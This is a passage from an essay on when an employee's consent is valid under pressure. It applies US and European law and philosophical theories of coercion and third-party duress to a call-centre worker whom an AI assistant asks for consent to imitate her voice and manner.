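There is a good case for this approach. A company that offers a job on unattractive terms takes nothing from the applicant, who can turn it down and be no worse off. People accept night shifts, uniforms and drug tests because they value the pay more, and those who particularly dislike a term can look for an employer without it. Both sides also know the terms in advance, whereas a European employer may not learn whether its employees' consent counted until a regulator investigates. Most importantly, the approach lets workers decide for themselves. An agent who would gladly sell an imitation of her phone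 manner for a share of the savings may object if a regulator tells her that she is too dependent to agree.

In *Jennings v. Minco Technology Labs* (1989), Brenda Jennings objected to her employer's new programme of random urine tests. She argued that she could not afford to lose her job, so any consent she gave would be illusory. A Texas appeals court rejected this argument. It reasoned that a competent adult's power to make contracts cannot depend on how much money she has, because the law would then have one set of rules for rich people and another for poor people. The worry is reasonable, because if need invalidated consent, nobody could safely make a contract with people in need, which would leave them worse off.

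However, the case for the American approach is weakest for employees like Jennings, who already had the job when the company introduced the tests. An applicant who refuses a term loses an offer, but an employee who refuses loses her income and perhaps her health insurance, and she may have moved house or turned down other work to take the job. Defenders are right that, as a matter of contract, at-will employment never promised her that the terms would stay the same, but that doesn't show that she agreed to the new term in any fuller sense than preferring it to dismissal.

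Illinois has one of the country's strictest privacy laws, but a worker there may still have to sign a release or leave. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. Before a private company collects one, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a "written release". In employment, the Act defines this as "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". European regulators would treat that condition as proof that consent was not free, but Illinois includes it in the definition of the release an employer needs.

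The Act still gives workers some protection. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to see her payslips. She alleged that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the law took effect. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan could count as a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The legislature has since limited each person to one recovery. The threat of large damages makes companies tell people what they collect, but White Castle could have avoided the claim by making its staff sign a consent form.

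Wiretap law, which restricts listening to and recording other people's conversations, also has an exception for consent. Under the federal statute, a private party may record a call if one person on it agrees beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An employee who works under a recording policy she knows about may count as having agreed. Some states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent, so companies play a recorded announcement and treat callers who stay on the line as having agreed.

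Courts limit how far such consent extends. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a federal appeals court considered the case of a woman who sold advertising by telephone. Her employer had told staff that it monitored sales calls, but would listen to personal calls only long enough to identify them as personal. A supervisor listened as she told a friend about a job interview. The court held that by accepting the policy she had consented only to the monitoring it described, and that knowing an employer is able to listen is not consent. An American employer that wants to rely on a job's terms should therefore put them in writing. A policy of recording calls "for quality purposes" only weakly supports a claim that the agents agreed to let the company copy them.

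### Garrity v. New Jersey

The United States Supreme Court has found that the threat of dismissal can be coercive. In the early 1960s New Jersey investigated police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets. Investigators warned each officer that the state might use his answers to prosecute him, and that he could refuse to incriminate himself but could lose his job for refusing. The officers answered, and prosecutors used the answers to convict them. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a choice between one's livelihood and self-incrimination was "the antithesis of free choice". The Court overturned the convictions because the statements were coerced.

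Four justices dissented. Justice John Marshall Harlan thought the officers had spoken voluntarily, because they had heard their rights and faced no physical or psychological pressure of the usual kind. Many employees who click Accept also understand the choice, and nobody has shouted at them.

*Garrity* does not directly help most workers. It applies to government employers, because the Constitution's protection against self-incrimination does not bind private ones, and it concerns the use of statements in criminal trials. A year later, in *Gardner v. Broderick*, the Court indicated that a city could dismiss an officer for refusing to answer narrow questions about his duties, as long as it did not require him to give up his immunity from having the answers used to prosecute him.

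Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that accepting a job's terms is always consent. The officers faced the same loss as an Illinois worker who refuses to sign a release. But New Jersey had no right to make its officers give up a constitutional protection to keep their jobs, whereas Illinois lets a company make a fingerprint scan a condition of work. Under American law, whether the threat of dismissal undermines consent therefore depends on whether the employer was entitled to attach that condition to the job, and private employers usually are.

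### The call-centre case under each approach

Suppose first that the call centre is in Germany, so that the GDPR and section 26(2) both apply. Consent given in response to the assistant's request would almost certainly not be a lawful basis. The employer can see who declined, the manager has "encouraged" everyone to accept, and a good part of the employee's pay depends on scores that she cannot check. The company would have to prove that refusing had no adverse consequences, and it could hardly do so while a drop in her score remained unexplained. The factors in section 26(2) don't help the company either. The message offers her no benefit, and her interest conflicts with the employer's if the imitation might take over her work. An extra day of leave would be an economic advantage, but a small one compared with the risk that she is helping to build her replacement.

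The company might instead rely on legitimate interests. It would have a reasonable case for using pooled calls to learn how agents handle refunds, if it removed the private calls and told staff what it was doing. Imitating one named agent is much harder to defend. The company would have to explain why the pooled calls were not enough, and the agent's interests in her voice, manner and livelihood would weigh heavily against it. Under present law, it may have no lawful way to build the imitation unless it first changes the conditions under which it asks for her consent. Article 88 bis would strengthen the company's claim to a legitimate interest in developing AI, but the agent's interests could still outweigh it.

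If the same call centre were in Illinois, the company would need a written release, which can be electronic, to copy her voice by way of a voiceprint, and it could dismiss her if she refused to sign. The biometric law would not apply if the system learned only her wording and timing. She consents to recording by working under a policy she knows about, and callers consent by staying on the line after an announcement. Because of *Watkins*, the company should still rewrite the policy to mention the imitation. It should also be careful about licensing her cloned voice to other firms, since the Act forbids a company to sell or otherwise profit from voiceprints, even with a release.

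The manager's use of the word "encouraged" would probably make no legal difference in Illinois, since the company could have required the employee to accept. For the same reason, her release would protect the company well against a lawsuit but wouldn't be good evidence that she was willing to let the company copy her.

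## Telling pressure that invalidates consent from pressure that does not

If pressure made the call-centre employee's consent invalid, the company would wrong her by copying her, even if the law allowed it. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of pressure invalidate consent.

### Threats, offers and the bonus

"Accept or we'll dismiss you" is a threat, and "accept and we'll give you a day's leave" is an offer. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she does not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off if she does. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce. Whether a proposal would make her worse or better off depends on what her situation is compared with, which philosophers call the baseline.

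In an influential 1969 article on coercion, Robert Nozick described two baselines for judging whether a proposal is a threat. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what ought to happen. They usually coincide. A pedestrian normally keeps both his wallet and his life and has a right to both, so a mugger threatens him on either baseline.

In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises not to beat him tomorrow if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual morning, but a threat compared with the moral baseline, what he has a right to, because nobody may beat him or own him. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer, the other main figure in this debate, used the moral baseline for questions of wrongdoing and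 responsibility but thought other baselines useful for other questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

The choice of baseline affects whether the call centre is making a threat or an offer. Suppose it has paid every employee a £500 bonus each December for six years, and this year the manager says that only those who accept the assistant's request will get it. On the statistical baseline this is a threat, because an employee expects the £500 and will lose it by refusing. Nozick's rule gives the same answer, since she prefers the course of events that includes the bonus. On the moral baseline the answer depends on what the company owes her. If her contract promises the bonus, or she has already met the targets for it, the manager is threatening to keep her money. If the company may stop paying the bonus whenever it likes, he is offering her £500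 for her consent.

Insurers raise the same problem when they charge more to customers who don't share data from their fitness trackers or cars. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* (Loi, Hauser and Christen, 2020) prefers the statistical baseline for these cases, because customers rarely have a moral right to a particular price, so on Wertheimer's approach insurers would hardly ever threaten anyone. An insurer that adds a discount for sharing data and leaves its existing prices alone makes an offer. If it raises the price of the old policy to push customers into sharing, it makes a threat. If it has to raise that price to stay solvent, it is only giving a warning, because the increase is not meant to influence customers' choice.

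By this reasoning, a call centre that cancels everyone's bonus to save money is not threatening anyone. Loi and colleagues also define the baseline by what a reasonable customer would expect, so a company cannot turn its threat into an offer by cancelling the December bonus and announcing a £500 "participation bonus" in January.

The statistical baseline works well for catching such tricks but is a poor guide to whether consent is valid. If a company had always docked the pay of agents who refused its requests, a promise to skip the deduction once would count as an offer. The baseline also counts "do your job or I'll fire you" as a threat, though an employee who agrees to do her job for that reason consents validly. The moral baseline avoids both mistakes if one asks the right question about entitlement. An agent may have no right to the bonus and still have a right that her employer not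 make it depend on giving up her voice.

### When no alternative is acceptable

Some employees accept because they need to pay rent, not because of anything anyone proposed. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that such a choice can be as involuntary as one made under threat. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein 2022) describes her view that a choice is non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because she believes that her alternatives are unacceptable. In a passage from her book quoted in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, Olsaretti likens a man who hands over his money at gunpoint to a worker who takes any wage on offer to escape severe hardship.

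Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, explains the view with two of her examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her leaving, but her staying is non-voluntary because she stays only to avoid dying on the way. Wendy lives in a city behind a fence she could never cross, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there. A mistaken belief can also make an action non-voluntary. A bank manager who opens the safe for a robber with an empty gun acts non-voluntarily if she thinks he will shoot.

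However, the person choosing does not decide whether an alternative is acceptable. Someone who considers champagne the only acceptable drink is not forced to drink it. Colburn would count an alternative as unacceptable only if it involves serious harm, beyond what a person could reasonably be expected to bear. If an employee consents because she would otherwise lose her home, her alternative would meet that standard, whatever her manager said or meant.

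Life-saving surgery is the standard counterexample to the claim that having no acceptable alternative invalidates consent, and *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* calls it decisive. A patient who will die within 24 hours without an operation has no acceptable alternative and agrees for that reason, yet the surgeon does not wrong him by operating. Wertheimer made the same point about work, in a passage quoted in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026). He argued that if we were unemployed and close to starvation, we would want to be able to accept even an unattractive job and have others treat our consent as valid.

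The view would also void many employment contracts, since people often take jobs because they could not otherwise pay for food and housing. As in *Jennings*, the worry is that poor people would lose the power to make contracts, which Bornschein argues would make it even harder for them to escape poverty. This is less of a problem for a worker who can quit at any time, because she has no lasting obligation for anyone to enforce.

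Defenders of Olsaretti's view can reply that it rules out fewer contracts than this suggests, because an agent who would do the same work even if she had other good options has chosen it voluntarily. This reply does not cover the patient, who would skip the operation if he could live without it. But Olsaretti (2008), in a reply to Colburn, presents voluntariness as a condition for making people bear the costs of their choices. Defenders could therefore say that the patient should not have to bear the whole cost of the operation, and still accept that he gave the surgeon permission.

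Olsaretti has also suggested, in an exchange that Bornschein reports, that a forced bargain may be unjust only if the other party intentionally and avoidably helped to force it. For example, a guide does nothing unjust by letting a lost traveller follow him out of the desert, but he does if he first makes the traveller sign up for ten years' work at subsistence wages. Bornschein doubts that even the guide who demands the contract forces anyone, since the traveller was already lost. That is true, but the guide chose the terms. An employer that knows its agents cannot afford to leave, and uses this to get permission to use their voices, is more like that guide than like the surgeon.

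That reply means that lacking an acceptable alternative is not enough to make a bargain unjust, because what the other party did also matters. Kiener and Patterson argue that someone can be under duress even with an acceptable alternative. They imagine a supplier who learns that a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to meet a deadline and demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as damaging as missing the deadline, so the manufacturer could reasonably refuse, but if it pays, it still pays under duress. An employer therefore cannot defend a threat just by showing that the employee could reasonably have refused.

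### The Complaint Principle

In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) compares two customers who want to enter a nightclub's VIP area. One says he will stop coming if the owner refuses, and the other says he will spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000 that it can't afford to lose, so the owner lets each of them in. The owner is under the same pressure both times, but his consent is valid only in the first case, because a customer is entitled to take his money elsewhere but not to spread lies.

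Pressure that leaves consent valid can be stronger than pressure that invalidates it. Kiener's *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* gives the example of someone who needs to pay the mortgage and is offered £1 million for a sofa. The offer is almost impossible to refuse, yet the sale is valid. If the buyer had instead threatened a beating, the seller's consent would be invalid, even if this seller found a beating easier to face than the loss of a million pounds.

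Dougherty's explanation is the Complaint Principle. Consent is normally invalid when three conditions hold:

1. The person consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusal.
2. She has a legitimate complaint about that person making the penalty depend on her answer.
3. Her complaint concerns the way the penalty changes her incentives to refuse.

On this reasoning, the employee can complain if the company copies her voice, and the company can answer that she agreed. She can reply that she agreed only because the company threatened her, which it had no right to do. The threat defeats the company's answer, so her complaint about the copying stands.

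The second condition covers penalties that fall on other people. A manager might say that the whole team will lose its early finish on Fridays unless everyone accepts. The employee might happily give up her own Fridays but not her colleagues', and she can fairly complain that the manager has made their free time depend on her voice. The third condition excludes complaints about other things. If the club owner's spouse threatens in a humiliating way to stop coming, the owner can complain about the humiliation but has still given valid consent. Dougherty allows one exception to the principle, but only when the pressure comes from someone other than the recipient of the consent.

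The principle leaves open which complaints are legitimate at work. Kiener and Patterson offer a workable standard, though they developed it for contracts. An employer may insist that people do their jobs and may dismiss them for legitimate business reasons. If it threatens dismissal to get something unrelated to job performance, such as a waiver of legal claims, it loses the standing to rely on the agreement. By this standard, a company that hires an actor to record training data may insist that the actor supply a voice. If it threatens to dismiss an agent hired to answer calls unless she agrees to be imitated, it cannot rely on her agreement, because being imitated is unrelated to her job.

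A right to do something does not always include a right to threaten it, so an American employer's right to dismiss an employee for no reason does not by itself give it a right to threaten her with dismissal for refusing a fingerprint scan. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke* (1954), which Kiener and Patterson discuss, a creditor threatened a debtor with criminal prosecution over an unrelated matter unless he agreed to pay. The court held that an agreement obtained this way is void, even though people have a right to start such a prosecution and the debt may have been real. Illinois permits employers to threaten dismissal over a fingerprint scan, but that does not make the employee's consent morally valid.

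Dougherty sets no minimum size for a threatened penalty to invalidate consent. Kiener points out that a threat to break someone's window may be too slight to do so, because the owner might be able to escape the threat another way or claim compensation afterwards. An employee whose manager threatens her with worse shifts can rarely do either, so Dougherty's position seems better for the workplace.

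### The Subjective Principle

The Complaint Principle assumes that the person knows what would happen to her if she refused, but the call-centre employee can only guess. *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty 2020) proposes the Subjective Principle for such cases. A person's consent is invalid if she consents because she believes or suspects that she would suffer a penalty for refusing, and if that penalty would be illegitimate, meaning that it would wrong her. Consent can also be invalid for other reasons.

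**She believes or suspects that she would be penalised.** Someone who dances because a stranger is pointing a gun at him is equally unfree whether or not the gun is loaded. Suspicion can be enough because a mere risk can also coerce, as when an attacker threatens to spin the chamber of a revolver with one bullet in it and fire. Dougherty notes that vagueness can help someone who wants a yes, because he can deny having made a threat and remains free to punish or not, while cautious people are tempted to comply. The person asking may not know himself whether he means it as a threat. The employee therefore does not have to establish what her manager meant by "encouraged". Dougherty sets no minimum level of suspicion, but a very faint suspicion will rarely be what makes someone agree.

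**The penalty would be illegitimate.** A player refuses a steroid test, and his coach tells him to take the test or leave the team. He takes it only to keep his place, but his consent is valid because the coach is entitled to drop players who refuse. His consent would still be valid if a reliable source had misinformed him about the coach's contract and he believed the coach had no such authority. Whether a penalty is legitimate is a matter of fact, so people can be wrong about whether their own consent is valid.

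At work, employees may well make the opposite mistake. An employee might assume that the company has the right to dismiss anyone who won't share her voice. If the company has no such right and she agrees for fear of dismissal, her consent is invalid, even though she sees nothing to complain about. Other losses from refusing are legitimate. For example, if she doesn't let the assistant record her calls, she will have to type up her notes herself. The company does not wrong her by this, provided it gives her time to do it.

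**The belief or suspicion causes her to consent.** In Dougherty's example, a father who fears that his child will cancel his visit threatens to destroy the child's old possessions if that happens. The child finds the threat disturbing but wants him to come anyway, so he is not trespassing when he arrives. Similarly, an agent who is proud of her phone manner and wants the company to use it can validly accept despite her manager's threat. If a colleague accepts because the threat frightens her, her consent is invalid.

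### Recipients who neither caused the fear nor knew of it

Under this principle, a recipient of consent can wrong someone while acting in good faith. An employer may never have punished a refusal and may have no idea that an employee is afraid. If she accepted out of fear of an illegitimate penalty, the employer still lacks valid consent and wrongs her by doing what she agreed to. Dougherty admits this drawback and says he has no knock-down argument for accepting it. He defends the principle largely by pointing to weaknesses in rival principles, which add a condition about the recipient.

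On the narrowest rival account, fear invalidates consent only if the recipient of the consent intended to cause it. This fits the idea that coercion is wrong because it uses people as tools, but it leaves out recipients who frighten others unintentionally. A violent husband may think himself decent and not realise that his wife agrees out of fear. A boss who offers an employee an undeserved benefit in return for sex may intend only a bargain, but the employee can still infer that someone who breaks company rules to reward her might break them to punish her.

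Dougherty gives a counterexample to a broader rival view, on which fear invalidates consent only if the recipient caused it or wronged the person through his part in it. Leo emails a new flatmate, Ally, to ask whether he can use Ally's breadmaker while Ally is away on a retreat. Ally says yes, but only because people in the last flat bullied Ally for refusing a similar request, and then becomes unreachable. Leo has done nothing wrong and can't reassure Ally now, but Ally's consent is still invalid. It would be just as invalid if Ally had offered unprompted, so the explanation can't be that Leo caused the fear by asking. And if failing to reassure Ally earlier counted as causing the fear, almost everyone would meet the view's condition.

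On the most plausible rival views, whether consent is valid depends on what the recipient could have known. Duties are supposed to guide conduct, and people cannot be guided by facts hidden from them. It seems permissible to light a gas stove in perfect condition, even if it leaks in a freak accident and kills a neighbour. Similarly, perhaps a recipient may rely on a yes unless he has specific evidence of fear. Dougherty replies that the same argument would apply to every other condition for valid consent. If an adult sleeps with a minor who looks ten years older and carries a flawless fake passport, the adult's ignorance may be an excuse, but the minor's consent is still invalid.

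A weaker version requires only that the recipient has evidence of a general risk that anyone who agrees may be afraid. Everyone has that evidence, so consent is invalid in the same cases under this version as under the Subjective Principle. The two differ only over why it is invalid, and Dougherty uses an example to decide between them. A guest goes home from a party in a leather jacket that looks exactly like his own, and later finds a stranger's wallet in the pocket. He is not to blame, but he has to return the jacket and bear the burden of doing so because it belongs to someone else, regardless of what he could have known.

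The jacket example is a convincing guide to what should happen after a mistake is discovered. A company that learns an agent agreed out of fear may be blameless, but it should stop using her calls and undo what it can. The example is less helpful beforehand, because a company can't act on a fear it can't detect. But an employer's ignorance is rarely as innocent as Leo's, because the employer pays the wages, decides how the assistant asks for consent, and can find out what its staff are afraid of.

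### Four versions of the call-centre case

The table applies the tests to the employee's yes. In each version she accepts, and the company would wrong her by penalising a refusal.

| Version | Threat or offer? | Olsaretti's test | Dougherty's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager threatens dismissal | Threat on both baselines | Involuntary if she accepts because losing the job would mean serious hardship | Invalid if the threat is why she accepts |
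| The company offers a new bonus on top of her usual pay | Offer on both baselines | Voluntary, unless she accepts because she needs the bonus to avoid serious hardship | Nothing invalidates it, unless she accepts because she also fears a penalty |
| Nobody threatens her, but she reasonably fears a lower score | No proposal to classify | Involuntary only if the lower score would mean serious hardship | Invalid if the fear is why she accepts, even if nobody would have lowered her score |
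| Nobody threatens her, and her fear is unfounded | No proposal to classify | Same as for a reasonable fear | Invalid if the fear is why she accepts, though the company may be blameless |

An open threat is the easiest kind of pressure to judge. If a company threatens an employee, her consent is valid only if she would have agreed without the threat, and the company is in no position to assume that she would have.

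The bonus is usually acceptable, and the sofa example suggests that a large one is no worse than a small one. Some philosophers think that offers can coerce. Kiener cites Joel Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. David Zimmerman takes the narrower view that an offer coerces only if the person making it is keeping the other from something better. A call centre that bars its agents from working for competitors, then offers them a bonus that they need for the rent, comes close to meeting this condition. Dougherty leaves the question of offers largely open, but suggests asking whether the person could legitimately complain about receiving this one. A bonus also shows how much the company wants agents to consent, and an agent may suspect that she would lose more than the bonus by refusing.

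If she does, her case is the third version, where her fear is reasonable because the scores are opaque. Her consent is then invalid even if her manager would never change her score.

The fourth version is the least certain. Suppose an outside office collects the answers and never shows them to her manager. The company has told her this, but she doesn't believe it because her last employer punished people who said no. Dougherty considers requiring that the evidence support the fear and has no strong objection to this, but decides against it. Someone who knows that a person is agreeing only to avoid a beating cannot justify going ahead by pointing out that the person has no reason to expect one. This argument is persuasive when the company can see that she is afraid, and less so when it has no sign of her fear.

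If her fear is unfounded, the company can show her how it handles refusals and ask again. A yes that she then gives for her own reasons is valid. If her fear is reasonable, the company has to change whatever makes it reasonable before asking again.

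## Judging consent when the pressure comes from someone other than the asker

Like a robbery victim, a man who pays a thug to avoid a beating has not validly consented. If he hires a bodyguard instead, he owes the fee, and the money belongs to the bodyguard once he has paid, even though he would never have agreed to the fee without the threat. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, uses these cases to pose a puzzle. If the threat means that the man hasn't really consented, it should make no difference who gets the money.

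In another case, the thug orders the man to pay a bystander who knows nothing about the threat. Enoch thinks this is closer to the bodyguard case than to the robbery, but is less sure of it.

At work, an employee can give consent to one party under pressure from another, as when a manager pressures her to let an outside company use her voice. Enoch warns that if wrongful pressure always voided consent, no matter who received the consent, almost all real-world consent might be invalid, since people rarely choose in perfectly just conditions. But if pressure counted only when it came from the party receiving consent, a company could let someone else make the threats and still have valid consent.

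### Acting on consent that a threat has voided

Millum holds that an illegitimate, controlling threat voids consent no matter who makes it. A threat is controlling if the person could not reasonably be expected to resist it, so "Your money or I mock you!" is not controlling. A woman who tells her boyfriend to pay rent or she will leave him does not void his consent, because her threat is legitimate. Someone who makes an illegitimate, controlling threat takes over a decision that belongs to another person, and this is true whoever benefits.

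The best support for this view is a case in which a woman gives $500 to an innocent man because someone else has threatened to beat her. He hides the money in his mattress. Once she is safe, she asks for it back, and he clearly ought to return it. Millum argues that this is because the transfer was never legitimate.

But void consent does not settle what the recipient should do. Suppose the woman must get a tattoo to avoid the beating. The tattooist can't stop the threat, and she would rather have the tattoo. Millum thinks he may go ahead if that is a "reasonable joint decision", meaning one they would reach if each took the other's viewpoint as seriously as their own. If he had an easy alternative that she preferred, he would not be allowed to tattoo her. The recipient does not have to make large sacrifices, though. If she instead has to sell her bicycle for $100, a buyer who needs a bicycle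 and can't afford to give the money away may buy it.

Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, objects that a reasonable joint decision seems to be the same as valid consent. It requires the customer's request, it releases the tattooist from his duty not to touch her, and it leaves her no grounds to resent him or demand an apology, so it is hard to see what her consent lacked. Enoch also doubts that the $500 case shows the consent was invalid, since someone who finds cash may sometimes take it and still have to give it back when the owner turns up.

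These are good objections to calling the tattoo consent invalid, but they don't affect Millum's practical point that a recipient who knows about a threat has to consider what else he could do.

### What the recipient did and what the recipient owes

Kiener's own view is that consent is invalid if the recipient obtained it by coercion, but valid if coercion merely motivated it. A recipient can obtain consent by coercion in three ways:

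- He makes the threat himself or works with the person who does.
- He exploits it. A tattooist who charges the frightened woman five times his usual price has no valid consent to the price, though he still has it to the tattoo.
- He helps it succeed by denying her a way out that would cost nobody too much. The tattooist might know that the coercer is a fan of his work and would back down after one phone call.

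A recipient of consent who doesn't know about the coercion can also fail this test. Kiener imagines a man whose uncle is coercing him into donating a kidney to a cousin. Hospital policy would let the surgeon declare the man an incompatible donor and keep the reason confidential. The surgeon should have noticed the coercion but didn't, and never spoke to the man alone. The man's consent to the operation is invalid, even though the surgeon neither made nor knew about the threat.

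In the hardest case for this view, someone receives a stranger's online banking password, along with a video of the stranger writing it down at gunpoint. The stranger has already escaped. Logging in would plainly be wrong, but the recipient has not yet done anything that could have made the consent invalid. Kiener answers that logging in would itself help the coercion succeed, and so would invalidate the consent at that moment. Awkwardly, this implies that the consent is either valid or indeterminate until then.

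Gerver (2021) argues in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that consent is valid if the person chooses from options that include everything the recipient has a duty to offer, and none that both reduce her autonomy and are ones the recipient has a duty not to offer. A tattooist who cannot stop a third party's threat against a customer can meet this condition by offering the tattoo and leaving the choice to her. This view is attractive because recipients can check their own conduct, which they know more about than the coercer's. If a recipient knows of the threat and the consent is invalid, Gerver thinks he "implies a threat himself", that he will let her face the harm unless she does as he says. Kiener replies that the person with the banking password implies no threat to anyone.

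*Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) raises a different problem, about coercers who demand only that the victim consent. In their example, the recipient overhears the threat and promises not to do what she consents to. He has now offered her everything he owes, so her consent should be valid, but only as long as he doesn't act on it. They compare this to telling a friend he may borrow a car on Tuesday as long as he doesn't borrow it on Tuesday. Gerver denies that such consent is valid, but it is unclear how the theory can explain why.

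### Consent to one thing rather than another

Enoch argues that people always consent to one thing rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unspoken. The man facing the thug consents to paying rather than being beaten, but not to paying rather than keeping his money and staying safe. Which alternative matters depends on what he is entitled to, and from whom. The thug owes him the option of keeping his money in safety, so the man's consent does not entitle the thug to the money. The bodyguard doesn't owe him a life without thugs. Between him and the bodyguard, the threat is therefore a background circumstance, like an approaching flood, and his consent to the fee is valid.

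A bodyguard who is working with the thug loses this defence, because he too then owes the man the option of paying nothing and staying safe. The bystander's position changes if he merely knows about the threat. He can then take the money to protect the man and return it when the danger has passed. He owes the man this because it is little trouble for him and the man never agreed to let him keep the money rather than look after it.

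The contrastive account explains more of the cases than its rivals do, including why it matters who receives the consent, which Enoch thinks Kiener leaves unexplained. Its weakness is that it depends so heavily on entitlements. People who disagree about what a software company owes its customers' employees will disagree about whether those employees' consent is valid, and the account won't help them settle it.

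### Sincere requests and partly valid consent

Under the Complaint Principle, consent is normally invalid if the person gave it because of a penalty she can fairly complain about. Dougherty makes an exception, the Authorization Principle, for some consent given under pressure from a third party. Under the exception, consent is valid if the person sincerely authorises the recipient to act as an extension of her own agency, in circumstances beyond the recipient's control.

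Dougherty illustrates this with two bullies. The first will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She would rather lose the teapot, so she asks the bystander to smash it, and her consent is valid. The second will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. She asks, but the request alone saves her glasses, and she doesn't want the stranger to act on it. Her request is insincere, so the stranger doesn't have permission to pinch her.

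The exception can't help a recipient who made the threat. If the woman could control his behaviour, she would have him withdraw it.

Kiener thinks the exception covers too little. A tattooist might be able to save the woman by giving her either a small tattoo, which would seriously injure him, or a larger one, which would not harm him. If she controlled him, she would choose the small one. He offers only the larger one and she accepts. Her consent seems valid even though he isn't doing quite what she would have him do. Bajaj and Tomlin ask why sincerity should matter only under coercion. Someone who grudgingly answers "If you must" when a visitor asks to come in has still given valid consent.

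Bajaj and Tomlin conclude that consent can be partly valid. Consent given under severe coercion can weaken the recipient's duty not to act but cannot remove it, so the recipient also needs a compelling reason to act. The woman's wish to lose her teapot rather than her vase is such a reason, but the stranger has no reason to pinch her.

Their strongest argument is about how to describe what happened. In their main example, a woman agrees to sex with a man because someone else will otherwise kill her. They accept that the man acts permissibly if this is the only way to save her life. But they think calling the sex fully consensual would be mistaken and insulting to her.

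A drawback of this view is that the man still wrongs her by doing what she agreed to in order to stay alive, and she has no power to release him completely. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that she may not want to. Their view lets her permit the act and still insist that it wronged her, which the usual view rules out.

Enoch points out that degrees of validity don't solve the original puzzle, because the man owes the bodyguard the whole fee. Bajaj and Tomlin might answer that the thug never told the man to hire anyone, so nobody coerced him into that agreement.

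### Who receives the consent when an assistant asks

All these accounts concern people, so applying them to an AI assistant extends them beyond their original scope. The first question is whom the call-centre employee releases from a duty when she presses Accept.

Enoch distinguishes the one who performs an act from the one whom consent releases from a duty. A homeowner may have no right against a very young child that the child keep off the lawn, but have that right against the child's parent. The homeowner can then release the parent from the duty by consenting, to the parent, to the child walking on the lawn. The assistant is in roughly the child's position. It would carry out the copying, but the company decides whether the copying happens and keeps the result, and the employee would have her complaint against the company. The company therefore receives her consent.

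If her recordings also go to the developer, she has to release the developer too, and the same click can be valid consent for one recipient but not the other. Anyone judging her consent should list every party that would wrong her by acting without it, and check whether it is valid for each one.

The pressure can take one of three forms. The employer may pressure an employee through the assistant and benefit itself. The employer may pressure her while another party benefits, such as a developer collecting training data. Or she may be afraid even though nobody is pressuring her.

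### The employer presses and benefits

If the manager says he will dismiss anyone who declines and the company wants the imitation, no third party is involved. The company made the threat through the manager and the request through software. If she accepts because of the threat, her consent to the company is invalid on all six accounts. The Authorization Principle cannot make it valid, because the company controls the threat.

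Even if the manager acted alone and against company policy, the company has a weak claim to be like the innocent bystander. Unlike the bodyguard, who doesn't owe his client free protection from thugs, an employer owes its staff protection from its own managers. The company gave the manager his power over the employee's shifts and pay, and it can overrule him. If it should have known what he was saying, it is also in the position of Kiener's surgeon.

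### The employer presses and the developer benefits

Suppose that a separate developer wants recordings to train its own model. The manager wants the call centre to join the developer's pilot programme and says he will dismiss anyone who refuses. An agent accepts because of this threat. The table shows what each account seems to imply about her consent to the developer, and about the case in which she is simply afraid of her employer.

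| Account | The developer does not know of the threat | The developer knows, and only a recording will save her job | Nobody presses, but she fears her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millum | Invalid, though the developer is blameless | Invalid, but recording her may be a reasonable joint decision | No threat, so nothing in the account makes it invalid |
| Kiener | Valid, unless the developer should have known | Valid for the recording | No coercion, so nothing in the account makes it invalid |
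| Gerver | Valid if the developer offers all it owes her | Valid if the developer offers all it owes her | Valid if the employer offers all it owes her |
| Enoch | Valid | Valid for the recording, not for keeping it | Doubtful, because she does not know that she can refuse safely |
| Bajaj and Tomlin | Partly valid at most | Partly valid, so recording her is permissible but still wrongs her | No coercion, so the account does not apply |
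| Dougherty | Invalid, unless she sincerely wants the developer to record her | Valid if she sincerely asks for it | Invalid if she accepts to avoid an illegitimate penalty |

Kiener and Bajaj and Tomlin write about severe threats. Dismissal probably counts as one, but a worse shift might not.

The accounts differ most over a developer that doesn't know about the threat. They differ less if the agent later explains what happened and asks for her recordings back, because Millum and Enoch both think an innocent recipient should return what it can. Millum is less certain about a recipient who has already spent the money and can't easily recover it. Both parties then have a complaint against the coercer, and someone has to work out how to divide the cost. A developer that has already trained a model on her voice is in a similar position, since removing her voice could mean retraining the model.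 The employer should pay first, because it made the threat.

A developer may not always be able to claim ignorance honestly. Millum discusses researchers recruiting for a study of high blood pressure in rural Nigeria. A woman tells them that her husband makes such decisions, and returns the next day willing to take part. The researchers don't know that he threatened her, but they have reason to find out how the couple makes decisions, and to ask carefully, because their questions could put her in danger. A developer that collects recordings from people whose employer signed the contract has a similar reason to ask how the employer got them to agree.

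The accounts largely agree about what the developer may do once it knows about the pressure, and much depends on what the manager checks. If he sees only a list of who accepted, the agent is like the woman who has to ask for a pinch. Accepting is enough to save her job, so the developer can leave her name on the list without recording her, and recording her would be wrong under every account.

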